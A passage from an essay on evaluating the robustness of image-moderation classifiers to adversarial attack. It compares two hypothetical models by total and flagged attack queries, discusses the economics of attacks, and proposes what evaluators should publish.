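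| Surcharge for a flagged query | Cost of A | Cost of B | Costlier to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 | B, by a factor of 5 |
| 8 | 14,000 | 14,000 | Neither |
| 100 | 152,000 | 60,000 | A, by a factor of 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,502,000 | 510,000 | A, by a factor of 2.9 |

A surcharge of 0 might suit someone who queries a commercial image-moderation service directly. The surcharge of 1,000 is at the low end of Debenedetti and colleagues' estimate for social networks. That estimate is rough, but the evaluator only needs to know whether the surcharge is above or below 8. Even if the estimate were 100 times too high, A would still be costlier to attack.

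With a surcharge above 8, this ranking matches the laboratory ranking, but for a different reason. Model A costs more to attack as deployed because the attack on it sets off more alarms, and a new attack could change that even if the model stayed the same.

Suppose someone invents an attack on A that takes 20,000 queries, only 300 of them flagged. Attackers would switch to it once the surcharge exceeded 15. A would then cost more to attack than B only at surcharges between 8 and 50, and less outside that range. An evaluator therefore needs both counts for every attack that might be cheapest at some surcharge, not just for the one with the fewest queries.

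With a price, we can also ask whether an attack is worth carrying out. In *On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking*, Blocki, Harsha and Zhou (2020) built an economic model that predicts what share of accounts a rational attacker with stolen password data would crack. They applied it to breaches at Yahoo!, Dropbox, LastPass and AshleyMadison.

In the A and B example, such a model would need an estimate of what getting an image through is worth to the attacker. With the original attacks and a surcharge of 100, an attacker who values it at 50,000 times the base price would attack neither system. One who values it at 100,000 would attack only B, and one who values it at 200,000 could profitably attack either.

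### One number or several?

The argument for a single number is that people who read evaluations often have to make a choice. A platform that needs one image filter has to pick A or B, and it probably knows less about attacks than the evaluator does. If the evaluator reports two numbers and doesn't rank the systems, the platform has to do the harder part of the job. Separate numbers also let each company advertise only the one that makes its system look better. B's owner could mention only the 10,000 queries, and A's owner only the 1,500 alarms.

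*Risk Under Pressure* argues that computation can serve as a common measure because a suitable factor converts it into energy, time or money, so a ranking by computation also holds for the other three. This works if the same factor applies to everything being compared. But for A and B, most of the attacker's cost may come from losing accounts, which has no fixed relation to computation.

The argument for reporting several numbers is that the attacker and the platform, not the model, determine how much a flagged query should add to the total. Any single total for A or B assumes a weight for flagged queries, and a reader worried about a different attacker can't undo that assumption. A total of 14,000 could mean 14,000 queries with none flagged, or 2,000 queries with 1,500 flagged and each flag counted as 8 extra queries. A reader who has the query and flag counts can calculate a total for any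 weight.

This favors publishing the costs separately and combining them only when someone has to make a decision. The platform can then weight them for the attackers it expects. If its main concern is attackers who risk losing their accounts, it should choose A. If its main concern is customers who can query freely, it should choose B. If it expects both, it has to decide which group could do more harm, which no method of counting queries can settle.

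An evaluator who publishes the costs separately can still give advice, such as that B is costlier to attack if the surcharge is below 8 and A is costlier if it is above 8. That is short enough for a summary and keeps the assumption visible. Broad categories like NIST's could also help where attack counts are uncertain, since a new attack might easily reduce a count by more than the difference between two models.

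### What an evaluator should publish

The record for a comparison like this can be short. The entries below describe A and B as deployed, except for the last row. The details not given earlier are also invented.

| What to record | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Version, test date and active safeguards | Version 2, May 2026, all on | Version 5, May 2026, all on |
| What the attacker sent and received | JPEG file; full scores | JPEG file; label |
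| Goal and success rate | Altered image accepted; 100 of 100 | Altered image accepted; 100 of 100 |
| Attacks tried | Four with scores, three with labels | Three with labels |
| Average total queries | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Average flagged queries | 1,500 | 500 |
| Average rounds | 40 | 1,000 |
| Attacker's own work | 2 hours of computing, 5 of labor | 1 hour of computing, 5 of labor |
| Reusable preparation | None | None |
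| Queries through the other interface | 40,000 with labels | 1,000 with scores |

The evaluator should report the query counts for each attack tried and the success rates at several budgets. For a language model, the evaluator should also report the number of responses from the target and from any attacker model, and the number of tokens sent, returned and cached.

Some entries will be missing. An outsider who can't tell which queries raised an alarm should record the number of flagged queries as "unknown" instead of 0. Readers can then try several values, whereas a 0 would make the attack look risk-free.

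Someone who faces different prices can calculate their own costs directly from the record. Suppose a platform charges $0.001 per query and closes an account after seven flagged queries, and a new account costs $0.35. Each flagged query then adds about $0.05 in account costs. Getting one image past A would cost about $77 in fees and accounts, compared with about $35 for B.
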